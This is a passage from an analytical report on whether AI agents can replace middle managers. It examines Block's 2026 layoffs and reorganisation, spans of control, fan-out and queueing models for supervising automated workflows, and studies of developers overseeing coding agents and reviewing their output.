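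Enterprise resource planning is a close predecessor of the company world model, so the study supports Dorsey and Botha's hope that shared records can let junior staff make more decisions. But a company world model is also a communication technology, so the director can use it to see which test the engineer is running this morning and tell her to run another one first. Whether the engineer ends up making more or fewer of her own decisions will depend on how the director uses it.

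In *TBM 414*, the newsletter writer cutlefish objects that Dorsey and Botha largely ignore this question of power. Software that makes a company easier to understand also makes it easier to control, and staff may have no reason to accept that control as legitimate. Lin quotes Block's chief executive as wanting AI to connect "the people doing the work and the people making decisions about it". That wording assumes two separate groups, which fits badly with the promise that people at the edge will decide for themselves.

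Managers can also abuse their power, as in Lee's story of the manager who hid a talented engineer. A system that lets everyone see the same records would make that harder, but it would also give great influence to whoever decides what counts as progress and who may correct an entry. If the system lists an engineer as late because a supplier failed to deliver, she needs a person who can overrule it, and in most companies today that is her manager.

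### A department with no people in it

The University of Amsterdam is studying a more extreme arrangement, the "zero-person department", in which AI agents do all the work, including making day-to-day decisions and communicating with human colleagues and other teams. Corine Boon, a professor of human-resource management, and Tom van Engers, a professor of legal knowledge management, lead the project, called ZODIAC. They are simulating such a department with the accounting and consulting firm KPMG and a service centre of the Dutch interior ministry.

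The university's project description states that running a whole department without people is now technically possible, but gives no example of an organisation that does it. The EntCollabBench results make the claim doubtful for any department that has to work closely with others. Boon herself says that human involvement is very important to the success of such departments, so the zero refers only to people inside the department, not to those who supervise it.

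Many of the project's questions concern these supervisors. Van Engers asks how agents should report on their work so that somebody can audit it, and how people can intervene before something goes wrong. Boon asks how employees would gain experience if entry-level jobs disappeared, and whether anyone can stay alert for 40 hours a week when only complex and intense cases are left. If nobody can, each supervisor has fewer useful hours than they are contracted for, and Garicano's formula gives a smaller span. The project has not yet reported results.

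## What companies have changed so far

Block cut more than 40% of its jobs in 2026, and its business kept growing. It is less clear whether the company world model has taken over the work of the managers who left, because Block has emphasised its software and profit results. Other companies have also removed managers, but they gave various reasons, and some began before agents could do much coordination work.

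### Block's job cuts

On 26 February 2026, Jack Dorsey announced that Block would shrink from about 10,000 employees to 6,000. According to Observer's *Jack Dorsey Recasts Block as an A.I.-First Company* (2026), he said the company was not in trouble, and that AI tools and "smaller and flatter teams" had changed what it takes to run a business. He had considered cutting jobs gradually but chose a single large cut to avoid repeated rounds of layoffs. He also predicted that most companies would make similar changes within a year.

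Dorsey later described how he and his colleagues arrived at the number (Burleigh, 2026, *Twitter cofounder Jack Dorsey breaks down his thought process*). They asked how few people Block needed to keep its services running, how few it needed to satisfy regulators, and how few could keep its promises to investors while rebuilding the company around AI. These questions are about what Block has to deliver, so the answers don't show which of a manager's tasks an agent could already do.

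Accounts of the timing are hard to reconcile. Dorsey said the decision took about three weeks, while Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, told Fortune (2026) that it was "not an overnight decision" but the culmination of a long effort to use AI throughout the company. Block's own agent, goose, had been in use for about 18 months. Burleigh writes that Block's leaders tried new AI tools over the Christmas holidays and were impressed by models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex 5.3. Both models came out in February 2026, so either Block had early access or the account combines two separate periods.

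Dorsey said he had kept some extra staff in case the calculations contained mistakes, and admitted that they did. Hindustan Times' *Jack Dorsey's Block quietly rehires few from 4,000 fired staff* quotes several employees who announced on LinkedIn that they were back. One said Block had told him that his layoff was a "clerical error". A senior technical lead, the only member of his team to survive the cut, wrote that he spent two days convincing his superiors that he could not do the job alone, and that they then rehired some of his colleagues. Block had not commented, and a handful of posts cannot show how many people returned. But the technical lead's account suggests that the people who set the staffing numbers did not know how much work at least one team had.

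Observer's *Block CEO Jack Dorsey Takes A.I. Tools to Market* (2026) reports that Block completed the restructuring in the second quarter at a cost of $495 million. It also mentions a reported second round of layoffs in early November but doesn't give its size.

### The number of layers at Block

Dorsey's goal is for every employee to report to him with only two or three layers in between. The newsletter Savvy Monk puts the number at five when he described this goal, and adds that he admitted it sounds "ridiculous" in a traditional hierarchy. A rough calculation shows how much would have to change. If Block has 6,000 people below Dorsey, *k* layers of managers in between, and the same span of control *s* everywhere, then:

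*s* + *s*² + … + *s*^(*k*+1) = 6,000

| Layers between Dorsey and front-line staff | Span of control required |
|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 17.8 |

With three layers, each manager would have eight or nine direct reports. Dorsey and Botha put the traditional limit at eight in their essay, so an ordinary reorganisation could probably reach three layers without AI. Two layers would test their argument much better, because each manager would have to supervise about 18 people. Block may have had five layers only in its deepest departments, in which case its managers already averaged more than four direct reports.

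Block had also started removing managers before Dorsey credited AI. According to Engadget's *Block reportedly lays off almost 1,000 employees*, the company laid off 931 people in March 2025: 391 because their teams no longer fitted its strategy, 460 for poor performance or signs of it, and 80 managers to flatten the organisation. It moved another 193 managers into individual-contributor jobs. In his email to staff, Dorsey denied that he was replacing people with AI. He wanted the company to "move faster and with less abstraction".

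At least 273 people therefore stopped being managers a year before the company world model became public. The 2026 figure of 4,000 covers all kinds of staff, so comparing it with the 273 cannot show whether the removal of managers sped up.

### Software output after the cuts

Block's most detailed claims about AI concern software. In a shareholder letter filed with Block's *Form 8-K* (2026) in May, the company reported that each engineer was making more than 2.5 times as many changes to its live software in mid-April as in January. Block employed fewer people by April, so total output rose by less. If engineering shrank by 40%, like the company as a whole, the increase would be:

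2.5 × 0.6 = 1.5

Total changes would then have risen by half, still a large gain from a much smaller staff. But a count of changes measures activity, which agents can easily inflate.

Block reported that its rate of incidents after software changes was over 70% lower in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. It credited both AI and a broader effort to improve reliability. Dorsey announced the job cuts when the quarter was nearly two-thirds over, so the figure mostly reflects the larger workforce. Block said the rate kept improving in the two months after the reorganisation, which is some evidence that the loss of staff did not immediately increase faults.

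In early April, an agent called Builderbot made 15% of Block's software changes almost by itself, with a person deciding only whether to release each one. Block also used Builderbot and other AI tools to review over 90% of proposed changes. People still supervise by approving changes, but AI does much of the checking before they decide. An engineer who releases a change may still need a manager to tell her which of two projects comes first.

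Observer reported in February that goose saved Block's engineers an estimated eight to ten hours a week and had spread to other departments. Block estimated that by September 2025 goose was on track to save a quarter of all employees' time that year. These savings are far larger than the 1.3 hours a week that Copilot saved on email in the experiment by Dillon and colleagues, but goose also writes software and runs workflows. Observer does not explain how Block arrived at its estimates.

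Even if accurate, the estimate would not account for the whole cut. A company of 10,000 that saves a quarter of its working time could do the same work with 7,500 people, but Block kept about 6,000. The difference could come from better AI models since September, work the company stopped doing, or employees it had not needed.

### Profit and spending

Block's gross profit (revenue minus the direct costs of providing its services) was 24% higher in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. Growth was 27% in the first quarter of 2026 and 22% in the third. The cuts therefore did not visibly slow the business or speed it up. In August, Dorsey said that Block was developing and releasing products faster and that other companies could copy its strategy (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*).

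The effect on profit depends on the measure. *Block Quartalszahlen* (2026), an article from the German investor site Aktiencheck, reports that Block's adjusted operating profit, which leaves out certain costs, rose by 92% in the third quarter, to $923 million. Operating profit under standard accounting rules rose by only 5%, to $428 million. The article also reports growing loan losses and an expensive settlement with the American justice department, which may have offset some of the saving on staff in the smaller figure.

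Much of the growth came from Cash App, where the volume of consumer loans and instalment purchases rose by 40% to $19 billion. Lending more through existing software doesn't require better coordination among staff, so the company's profits are a poor test of whether a world model can replace managers. Weaker coaching or slower decisions might also take several quarters to affect profits.

Block's spending on product development also fell by much less than its headcount. Observer reports that the company spent $636 million on it in the third quarter, 11% less than a year earlier, while the restructuring had cut the workforce by over 40%. The cuts may have fallen mainly on other departments, or Block may have spent part of the saving on computing power and higher pay. Either way, the job cuts are a poor guide to how much cheaper it became to build products.

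### Agents as members of the team

In July 2026, Block released Buzz, a program in which employees and agents share a workspace. According to PYMNTS's *Dorsey’s Block Turns AI Agents Into Real Employees* (2026), agents join Buzz as members, and the program logs each action under the identity of the agent that took it. In a department like the one launching the product, a manager could use such a log to find out which agent told the printer that the packaging text was ready, but she would still have to discover that the message was wrong.

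Buzz also produces the kind of records a company world model needs, since messages, work and agents' actions are all in one place. How well it does this is uncertain. Observer cites developers on Reddit who found it "full of bugs" when they ran it on their own computers, and an AI consultant who liked having one program instead of seven. These are early impressions from a few outsiders, and Block's own staff may have had very different experiences.

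In November, Dorsey introduced Builderlab, a managed platform for other companies, built on Buzz. Block told shareholders that it expected its first revenue from "machine intelligence" in the last quarter of the year. Dorsey therefore has a commercial as well as a personal reason to describe the reorganisation as a success.

Ahuja expects agents to appear on companies' organisation charts next to human teams. At a conference in October, she said she had heard of a couple of companies already doing this, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending*. She thinks agents, like employees, need someone to develop them over time by giving them more context and telling them when their goals change. That would be new coordination work, and a company with hundreds of agents might need a lot of it.

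### Other companies that removed managers

Citigroup made one of the largest reductions in management layers, from 13 to eight. The bank began reorganising in 2023, before agents were widely used in offices, to simplify its structure and speed up decisions. The reduction shows how many layers a large company with a complicated structure can remove, whether or not it has AI.

Amazon's explanation was also about bureaucracy. It cut 14,000 corporate jobs in late 2025 to "remove organizational layers", according to Fortune (2026). Some months earlier, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, complained about middle managers who "want to put their fingerprint on everything", and said that removing them would let employees move faster and take more responsibility. A company can solve this problem by giving decisions to someone else, with or without AI, but a better information system would not stop managers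 who insist on having a say.

The same article reports that Meta's AI team has 50 employees for each manager, after the company spent several years reducing its middle management. This is one team of specialists, and the ratio does not show who helps them when they are stuck. Senior engineers may be doing much of a manager's work without the title.

Companies other than Block are also turning to player-coaches. In May 2026, Fortune reported that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had laid off 14% of its staff, citing AI as part of the reason, and had replaced managers with player-coaches. Squarespace, which sells website-building software, announced in November that it would cut about 19% of its workforce, around 300 people, mostly in product and engineering. Its chief executive, Anthony Casalena, wrote to staff that the company needed smaller teams and "more player coaches" because the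 way it had to work was changing faster than ever. In the memo, which Hindustan Times reproduces in *Squarespace layoffs*, he also says that the changes are not meant to reach a financial target.

Both cuts were less than half the size of Block's as a share of staff. They partly support Dorsey's prediction that other companies would follow, but a few technology firms are far from the majority he expected by February 2027. These firms also make software, as Block does, so they have more to gain from agents that write it than a hospital or a supermarket.

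### Spans and agents across many companies

Figures from Gusto, which runs payroll for small firms, suggest that managers' spans have also widened outside large technology companies. The firms it serves went from just over three workers per manager in 2019 to nearly six. Some of that increase may predate language-model agents, since the comparison starts in 2019. Six direct reports per manager is also well within the range that Dorsey and Botha describe as normal for a traditional hierarchy.

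The number of workers per manager, or span of control, can change without any reorganisation. A firm that gives fewer people the title of manager will report a wider span. If a firm hires ten workers without hiring a manager, its span also widens, perhaps because business is good rather than because the firm has changed how it coordinates work.

More large companies are extending their use of AI agents beyond trials. In its August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were doing so, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%.

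The two figures could fit together in several ways. Companies may need a year or more to redesign their work around agents, so the profit could come later. Employees may spend the time that agents save on other useful tasks, which would not show up as lower costs. Or the agents may be doing work of little value. The survey's headline figure for agents combines those that arrange meetings or compile reports with those that write software or answer customers, so it cannot show how much coordination work companies have handed over.

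### How much of the flattening AI caused

Block is a useful case for this question because its job cuts have several possible explanations besides AI. The first is over-hiring. The Decoder's *Block cuts nearly half its workforce as Dorsey credits AI* reports that the company grew from 3,900 employees in December 2019 to 12,500 three years later. Dorsey admitted that Block had hired too many people during the pandemic, and that he had mistakenly built separate organisations for Square and Cash App. Two organisations need two sets of managers, so merging them can make many management jobs unnecessary even without AI.

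Block had also been trying to limit its workforce for more than two years. In November 2023 it capped the number of employees at 12,000, and early the next year it laid off about 1,000. Dorsey then reorganised the company by type of work, so that engineers, for example, would no longer be divided between business units (Fortune, 2024). The company's share price had lagged during these changes (Bloomberg, *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet*, 2026). The price jumped by roughly 25% after the February 2026 announcement, which gave other executives a reason to present their own cuts in the same way.

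Some people who know the company doubt that AI was the main cause of the layoffs. Futurism's *Jack Dorsey Isn't Telling the Real Story About Block's AI Layoffs* quotes Dan Dolev, an analyst at the investment bank Mizuho, who thought that "the vast majority" of the cuts probably had nothing to do with AI. Aaron Zamost, the company's head of communications until 2020, heard from former colleagues that Block had shrunk its policy team and eliminated diversity and inclusion roles. This looked to him like ordinary cost management, since AI could not do all of the eliminated jobs. But he also argued that nobody, including Block, knows how much AI contributed. Neither man had inside information about how Dorsey decided how many jobs to cut.

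Over-hiring is an incomplete explanation too. The Decoder reports that Block earned around $500,000 in gross profit per employee from 2019 to 2024, and now aims for more than $2 million. Its latest forecast for 2026 is $12.6 billion, which gives the following amounts:

$12.6 billion / 10,000 employees = $1.26 million each

$12.6 billion / 6,000 employees = $2.1 million each

Even without the cut, gross profit per employee would have more than doubled. By that measure, Block was less overstaffed than before, although growth in lending may have raised profits without creating much extra work. The cut closed the gap between $1.26 million and the target, so a wish to reach the target could explain the cut as well as AI could.

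Companies can also cut jobs because of AI even when it has not taken over the work. In *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants you back*, Bussewitz (2026) reports that some companies have cut positions to free up money for developing and deploying AI. Announcements that only link layoffs to AI do not show whether a manager lost her job to free up that money or because an agent took over her reporting.

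Block's job cuts probably resulted from several causes together. The company had duplicate jobs and had already begun to flatten its structure, and better software tools probably let its engineers do more. There is much less evidence that agents took over enough of managers' coordination work to explain the cuts. Bloom and colleagues found that information technology was associated with wider spans of control in manufacturing firms, so such an effect would not be surprising.

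To measure it, researchers would need to compare similar companies that removed managers, some with agents and some without. They would have to count problems, as Garicano's formula requires, and record how long employees waited for decisions and how much coaching they received before and after the change. Job cuts and profits cannot replace these measurements, because a company that had too many managers would look successful after removing some, with or without agents.

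### Companies that brought people back

Some employers have reversed cuts they linked to AI, often enough for this to be called the "AI boomerang". The payments company Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again in 2025. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that it had relied too much on a chatbot to save money.

In June 2026, the carmaker Ford said that it had hired or promoted 350 experienced engineers because its AI tools for quality control had not worked as well as expected. Ford kept the tools and said that both they and the engineers' expertise had contributed to its gains in quality. Bussewitz, who reports both cases, notes that it is hard to know how common such reversals are. Companies tend to announce large layoffs but can rehire people one at a time without announcing it.

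Klarna and Ford brought back people who deal with customers or inspect products, which shows that executives can overestimate what AI will do in a job before they have tried running the company without the people who did it. Neither case shows that losing middle managers caused problems. Customers soon complain when a customer-service worker is missing, but a company may take much longer to notice the effect of removing a manager who used to spot when two teams were building the same thing.

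Hiring managers in finance, marketing, law and healthcare gave similar accounts to the staffing firm Robert Half. They said they had hired for jobs like the ones they had cut because the work required human oversight, quality control or skill in managing relationships. Robert Half makes money by filling jobs, so it has an interest in reporting this. Still, oversight and quality control remain when agents do the rest of the work, and companies that cut too deeply may have to hire people to do them.

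## How many automated workflows one person can supervise

If agents take over most of a department's routine coordination, the remaining staff have to divide their attention among many workflows. Engineers faced a similar problem when they wanted one person to control several robots, and they developed a way to estimate fan-out, the maximum number of automated workers or workflows one person can keep running without neglecting any.

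### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, imagine a simple robot crossing a field of trees and rocks. The user gives it a direction, and it travels until it meets an obstacle, then stops and waits. Neglect time (*NT*) is how long the robot makes acceptable progress without attention. Interaction time (*IT*) is how long the user needs to get it moving again. Each robot takes up *IT*/(*NT* + *IT*) of the user's time, so the number of robots that would fill all of it is:

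fan-out = (*NT* + *IT*)/*IT* = 1 + *NT*/*IT*

Suppose each workflow in the launch department runs safely for 25 minutes and then needs five minutes of the manager's time. After she helps one, she has 25 minutes to help five others before the first needs her again:

1 + 25/5 = 6

Neglect time depends partly on what the manager will accept. If she wants every reminder to be polite and accurate, she has to check the agent sooner than if she only cares that the printer gets the text by Thursday. A manager who distrusts an agent will also interrupt it earlier. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. Similarly, an agent that sends one message a day needs very little supervision, so a high fan-out is useful only if the workflows get enough done.

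The formula also assumes that the manager notices every stopped workflow at once and is free to help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped this assumption by adding the time a vehicle waits for its operator (*WT*):

fan-out = 1 + *NT*/(*IT* + *WT*)

If each workflow in the launch department waits five minutes for the manager, her fan-out falls from 6 to 3.5:

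1 + 25/(5 + 5) = 3.5

Cummings and Mitchell intended even this version as an upper limit, not as a prediction of how many vehicles a particular person could control.

### Why random timing creates long waits

The manager can keep up with six workflows without any waiting only if they stop exactly five minutes apart. In practice, three may stop together after a quiet half-hour. The simplest mathematical model of a queue shows how much this matters. If *ρ* is the share of her time that exceptions take up, then:

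mean wait = *IT* × *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*)

| Exceptions per hour | Share of time busy | Mean wait before she starts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 5 minutes |
| 9 | 75% | 15 minutes |
| 10.8 | 90% | 45 minutes |
| 11.4 | 95% | 95 minutes |

Exceptions less than double between the first row and the third, but the wait becomes nine times as long. A company that looked only at averages would see a manager with six free minutes an hour and might conclude that she could take on more work.

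The model assumes that exceptions arrive independently at a steady average rate and the manager handles them one at a time, in the order they arrive. Exceptions take five minutes on average, but many are shorter and a few are much longer. If every exception took exactly five minutes, the mean wait with the manager busy 90% of the time would be 22.5 minutes, so half of the 45-minute wait comes from the variation in handling time.

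The model also assumes that exceptions keep arriving however many are already waiting. That is reasonable for a manager with hundreds of workflows, each of which seldom needs her. If she has only a few, a stopped workflow can't raise another exception, so the queue cannot grow without limit. With the original 25 and 5 minutes as averages, and the other assumptions unchanged, the results are:

| Workflows assigned | Share of time busy | Mean wait | Workflows running at any moment |
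|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 2 minutes | 2.4 |
| 5 | 72% | 5 minutes | 3.6 |
| 6 | 81% | 7 minutes | 4.0 |
| 8 | 93% | 13 minutes | 4.6 |
| 10 | 98% | 21 minutes | 4.9 |

Doubling a manager's workflows from five to ten adds only 1.3 running workflows. Olsen and Goodrich describe the same plateau for robots, where beyond some point the user is overloaded and another robot adds nothing. Each extra workflow contributes less than the one before and makes all the others wait longer, with no sharp break at six.

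Agents can shorten the queue by asking fewer questions, but deciding when to ask is difficult because each question delays those from other agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person. An agent that lacks a fact, such as the longest delivery time a buyer will accept, can ask the person or search old records. Searching takes time and may fail, but it leaves the person free for questions that only she can answer. An agent with other work to do may do better to ask early, since it can keep working while it waits.

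Wang and colleagues prove that no ranking based on each agent's situation alone can always put the agents' questions in the best order, because the best question to answer first depends on which others are waiting. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks each, a method that accounted for how pairs of tasks delay each other reduced a combined measure of delays, searches and interruptions by an average of 18% to 31%, depending on which of three common rules for asking it was compared with. The researchers assume that every answer is correct and that the system can estimate how likely a search is to succeed, so the reduction would probably be smaller in an office.

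### Switching between unrelated tasks

Before the manager can resolve an exception, she has to remember what the workflow is for and what has happened so far. Cummings and Mitchell call this cognitive reorientation. They could not measure it separately because their software recorded when an operator selected a drone but not when she understood its problem.

A small switching cost can have a large effect on a busy person. Suppose reorientation adds three minutes to each five-minute exception. Six exceptions an hour now take 48 minutes instead of 30, so the manager is busy 80% of the time. The simple queue then gives a mean wait of:

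8 × 0.8/0.2 = 32 minutes

Without switching time, the wait was five minutes. The three minutes allowed for switching is an invented figure, and the true time depends on how much the workflows have in common. A manager whose workflows all concern packaging can apply what she knows from one to the next, but if she moves between packaging, hiring and travel bookings, she has to start afresh each time. Two managers with the same number of workflows can therefore have very different workloads.

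### Experiments with drone operators

In the simulations that Cummings and Mitchell review, one person controlled between one and 12 aircraft, or between one and eight ground vehicles. The range is wide partly because some operators steered the vehicles themselves, while others only changed their plans. Across several studies, performance fell markedly when operators were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example with 25 and 5 minutes, the manager passes 70% when she adds a fifth workflow.

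Cummings and Mitchell's own experiment had 12 participants, most of whom had military or flying experience. Each supervised four simulated drones in two half-hour sessions. The drones followed planned routes to their targets, but unexpected events required the operator to change the plans seven times in the easier session and 13 times in the harder one. Each participant used one of four versions of the software. The simplest showed the schedule as a table, while the most automated armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

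| Source of delay | Mean |
|---|---|
| The operator was working out and sending a response | 82 seconds |
| The drone was waiting while the operator helped another | 35 seconds |
| The drone needed help and the operator had not noticed | 264 seconds |

Most of the delay came from problems that operators had not noticed, even though they were not busy with anything else. Including the waits in the formula cut the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The reduction was 36% even with the most automated version, which should have left operators with the fewest tasks.

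Another version of the software warned of busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones, and some of the longest queues formed in their sessions. A dashboard that constantly suggests improvements could distract an office manager in the same way. However, only three people used each version, so the experiment is too small to rank the designs with confidence.

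Researchers can also test whether such formulas predict performance. In *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance*, Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich measured how well robots coped with neglect and how efficiently people could instruct them. From this they predicted how one user would perform with three robots, then compared the predictions with actual results. A company could do the same with its workflows before deciding how many to give each supervisor. It might need a better formula than the commonly used ones based on neglect time, since Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) report in *Fan-Out Revisited* that their new model is more accurate.

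### What carries over to office work

People solve complex problems one at a time, so problems that arrive together form a queue, whether they come from drones or from agents. Work can also be delayed when an office supervisor doesn't notice that a workflow has stopped. Software can reduce this delay by alerting her, but only if the agent detects that it needs help.

Delays usually do less harm in an office. A drone may miss its target while the operator is busy, but a workflow that stops at six in the evening can often wait until morning. If the launch manager handles such exceptions together twice a day, the number of workflows she can supervise depends on the total time the exceptions take, and her response speed hardly matters. But she has to respond quickly if the workflow that sends text to the printer on Thursday morning stops, because the department could lose its slot after a 45-minute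 wait.

Neglect time is also harder to measure in an office. An observer can record the moment a neglected drone flies into a dangerous area, but an agent can keep running after an error that nobody notices. A company may therefore record a neglect time of a week for a workflow that went wrong after an hour, and the calculated fan-out will be far too high.

The formula treats the vehicles as identical and independent, but workflows in a department often depend on one another. If the packaging workflow stops, for example, the printing workflow soon has to stop too. The drone operators could also concentrate on the vehicles for half an hour, interrupted only by occasional questions from a simulated commander, while a manager has to fit exceptions around meetings and coaching.

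### People who run several AI agents

Software developers provide the closest evidence so far, because many already run several coding agents at once. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers at a single research organisation who had done this. They most commonly ran three sessions at a time, and each developer's maximum ranged from three to eight. One developer also described handing small, isolated jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud, which suggests that the limit depends heavily on the type of work.

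The developers often started a second agent because they were waiting for the first. They then missed agents' requests for help, forgot what they had asked each agent to do, and found that agents had changed the same files. One described finding a session "stuck there". Another gave agents overlapping work and spent longer reconciling the results than the tasks would have taken in sequence.

Long and colleagues built a tool called ParallelPilot to reduce this overhead. It identifies tasks that depend on each other or change the same files, proposes which can run together, keeps a record of each session, and shows which agents need attention. Sixteen developers each worked on two small projects, one with the tool and one without. Each project had six tasks and a 20-minute limit.

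| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Agents they expected to supervise comfortably | 2.56 | 4.00 |
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Feeling of control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |

Developers completed 63% more tasks per minute with the tool, and noticed more often when an agent had finished or needed them. The tool probably shortened both the waits and the reorientation time in the formula. Developers also felt slightly more in control, but this could be due to chance, and they were no more successful at redirecting agents. One who preferred to work without the tool said she had ended up "not thinking as hard".

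Developers in the experiment did not have to review the code or merge it with the rest of the program, which is much of what makes supervision slow. The researchers only lightly checked that the finished tasks matched real changes. If the developers had had to examine every change, they might have managed fewer agents. But most were fairly new to working with parallel agents, so with practice they could manage more.

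*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which draws on interviews with 17 developers, has a similar limitation. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, so they could choose whether to watch the agents work and could easily review the results afterwards. Neither study shows how many long or difficult workflows one person can supervise, or whether anyone could keep this up for a full working week.

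### Fatigue among people who oversee AI

A survey of 1,488 full-time workers in the United States by the consultancy BCG and the University of California, Riverside, suggests that sustained oversight is tiring (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026, *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*). According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced "brain fry", defined in the survey as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. Workers who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk.

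According to Particle.news' *‘AI Brain Fry’ Emerges as Oversight of Multiple AI Tools*, workers with heavy oversight duties reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those with lighter duties. Workers felt more productive with two tools than with one, and more productive still with three, but perceived productivity fell with four or more.

These results do not mean that a person can supervise three workflows, because one tool might run dozens of workflows or none. All the answers are also self-reported, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. The question about brain fry attributed the fatigue to AI, so a worker who was tired for several reasons may still have answered yes.

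The survey also cannot show that oversight caused the fatigue. Bedard told Axios that the problem affected people whom others saw as high performers. Companies may give such people the most agents and the most other work, in which case they would be tired even without the agents. Help Net Security's *More AI tools, more burnout! New research explains why* reports that fatigue was also greater among employees who believed their company expected more output because of AI. But workers who used AI to spend less time on repetitive tasks reported less burnout. A manager might therefore benefit from an agent that collects status updates and still be exhausted if she has to check ten of them.

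### Human review when output doubled

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company where output grew faster than the time people had to check it. They analysed the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of completed software changes per engineer within a year, and the company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools.

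Changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI use probably caused much of this increase, but its exact share is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools. The company's total changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

| Share of changes that received | Before | After |
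|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The amount of detailed review per person hardly changed. The typical reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while the number of changes he approved without comment roughly doubled. The company's totals fit this picture. If the number of changes grew 3.1-fold and the share with a written comment fell from 39% to 21%, the number with a comment grew by:

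3.1 × 21/39 ≈ 1.7

That is only slightly more than the growth in the number of reviewers. The reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed work, and the company handled the rest with quick approvals and automated checks.

He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise, and AI-written changes did not seem to lead to more repairs in the following two weeks. But these measures do not capture faults that appear later or code that has become harder to maintain. Reviewers may also read a change carefully and approve it without comment. The study therefore shows that people left less evidence of scrutiny, but not how many mistakes they missed. The company was unusually favourable to AI, so the doubling of output may be close to the most that others can expect.

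*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public software projects at 224 organisations. Among contributors it classes as "fleet operators", the share of changes that another person formally reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. The share stayed at around 80% for changes without detectable AI use.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this kind of overload "oversight saturation" and warns that it can develop unnoticed long before anything fails. In the launch department, the only sign might be that the manager approves each message a little faster than she did last month.

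### When better agents raise the limit

Executives who want fewer supervisors can argue that each workflow will need less help as agents improve, and the formula partly supports this. If neglect time doubles from 25 to 50 minutes and each intervention still takes five, fan-out rises from 6 to 11. Waiting times can improve even more. In the simple queue, cutting exceptions from 10.8 to 5.4 an hour reduces the mean wait from 45 minutes to about four, provided the company does not then give the manager more workflows.

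Fan-out rises only if neglect time grows by a larger factor than the time each intervention takes, including any wait. If the remaining exceptions take ten minutes instead of five, the gain disappears:

1 + 50/10 = 6

Garicano's formula for a manager's span gave the same result when fewer but harder problems reached her. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that can work alone for a long time but needs its instructions in formal logic. Writing those instructions could take so much effort that the user has less free time than before.

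Interventions can also take longer because there is more to check. Suppose the manager needs two and a half minutes to understand where a workflow stands, plus six minutes for every hour of work the agent has done since she last looked. The table compares this with a workflow that takes her five minutes each time.

| Time the agent runs alone | Fan-out if each check takes 5 minutes | Fan-out if checking grows with the work |
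|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 6 | 6 |
| 50 minutes | 11 | 7.7 |
| 100 minutes | 21 | 9 |
| 250 minutes | 51 | 10.1 |

In the last column, fan-out cannot exceed 11, because each hour of an agent's work requires at least six minutes of the manager's time. Better agents therefore help most with tasks whose results she can check quickly, however long the work took. An agent may spend two days exchanging messages to arrange a meeting, but she can read the invitation in seconds. If the agent spends two days comparing packaging laws in 20 countries, she has much more to read.

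Evidence from software suggests that checking agents' work can take longer than checking people's. He et al. found that AI-written changes took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion than other changes of similar size by the same developer. *Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code. He et al. found no such increase. Neither result shows whether the extra time will shrink as agents improve.

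A more capable agent needs the manager less often under exception handling, but under approval it still has to stop before every action. If the agent works twice as fast, it reaches the next action in 12.5 minutes instead of 25, and fan-out falls to 3.5. The manager then supervises fewer workflows but gets the same amount of work done, because she can still approve only 12 actions an hour.

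## How often supervisors notice mistakes

A manager who has time to review an agent's work can still approve a faulty message. Suppose an agent drafts a message telling the printer that the lawyer has cleared the packaging text, when the lawyer cleared it only on a condition that nobody has met. To catch the mistake, the launch manager has to doubt the message, find the condition, and see that it hasn't been met.

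The department's agents might take 2,000 actions a week, such as sending reminders, moving meetings and updating tickets, with 1% of them faulty. The manager opens a random 10% of the actions and recognises 70% of the faults she opens. The number of faults she catches is:

2,000 × 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.70 = 1.4

The week has 20 faults, so more than 18 get through. She would catch none in almost one week in four (0.93²⁰ ≈ 0.23), and she could easily take that as a sign that the agents are doing well. If she opened every action, she would catch 14 faults, but this would take about 67 hours at two minutes per action.

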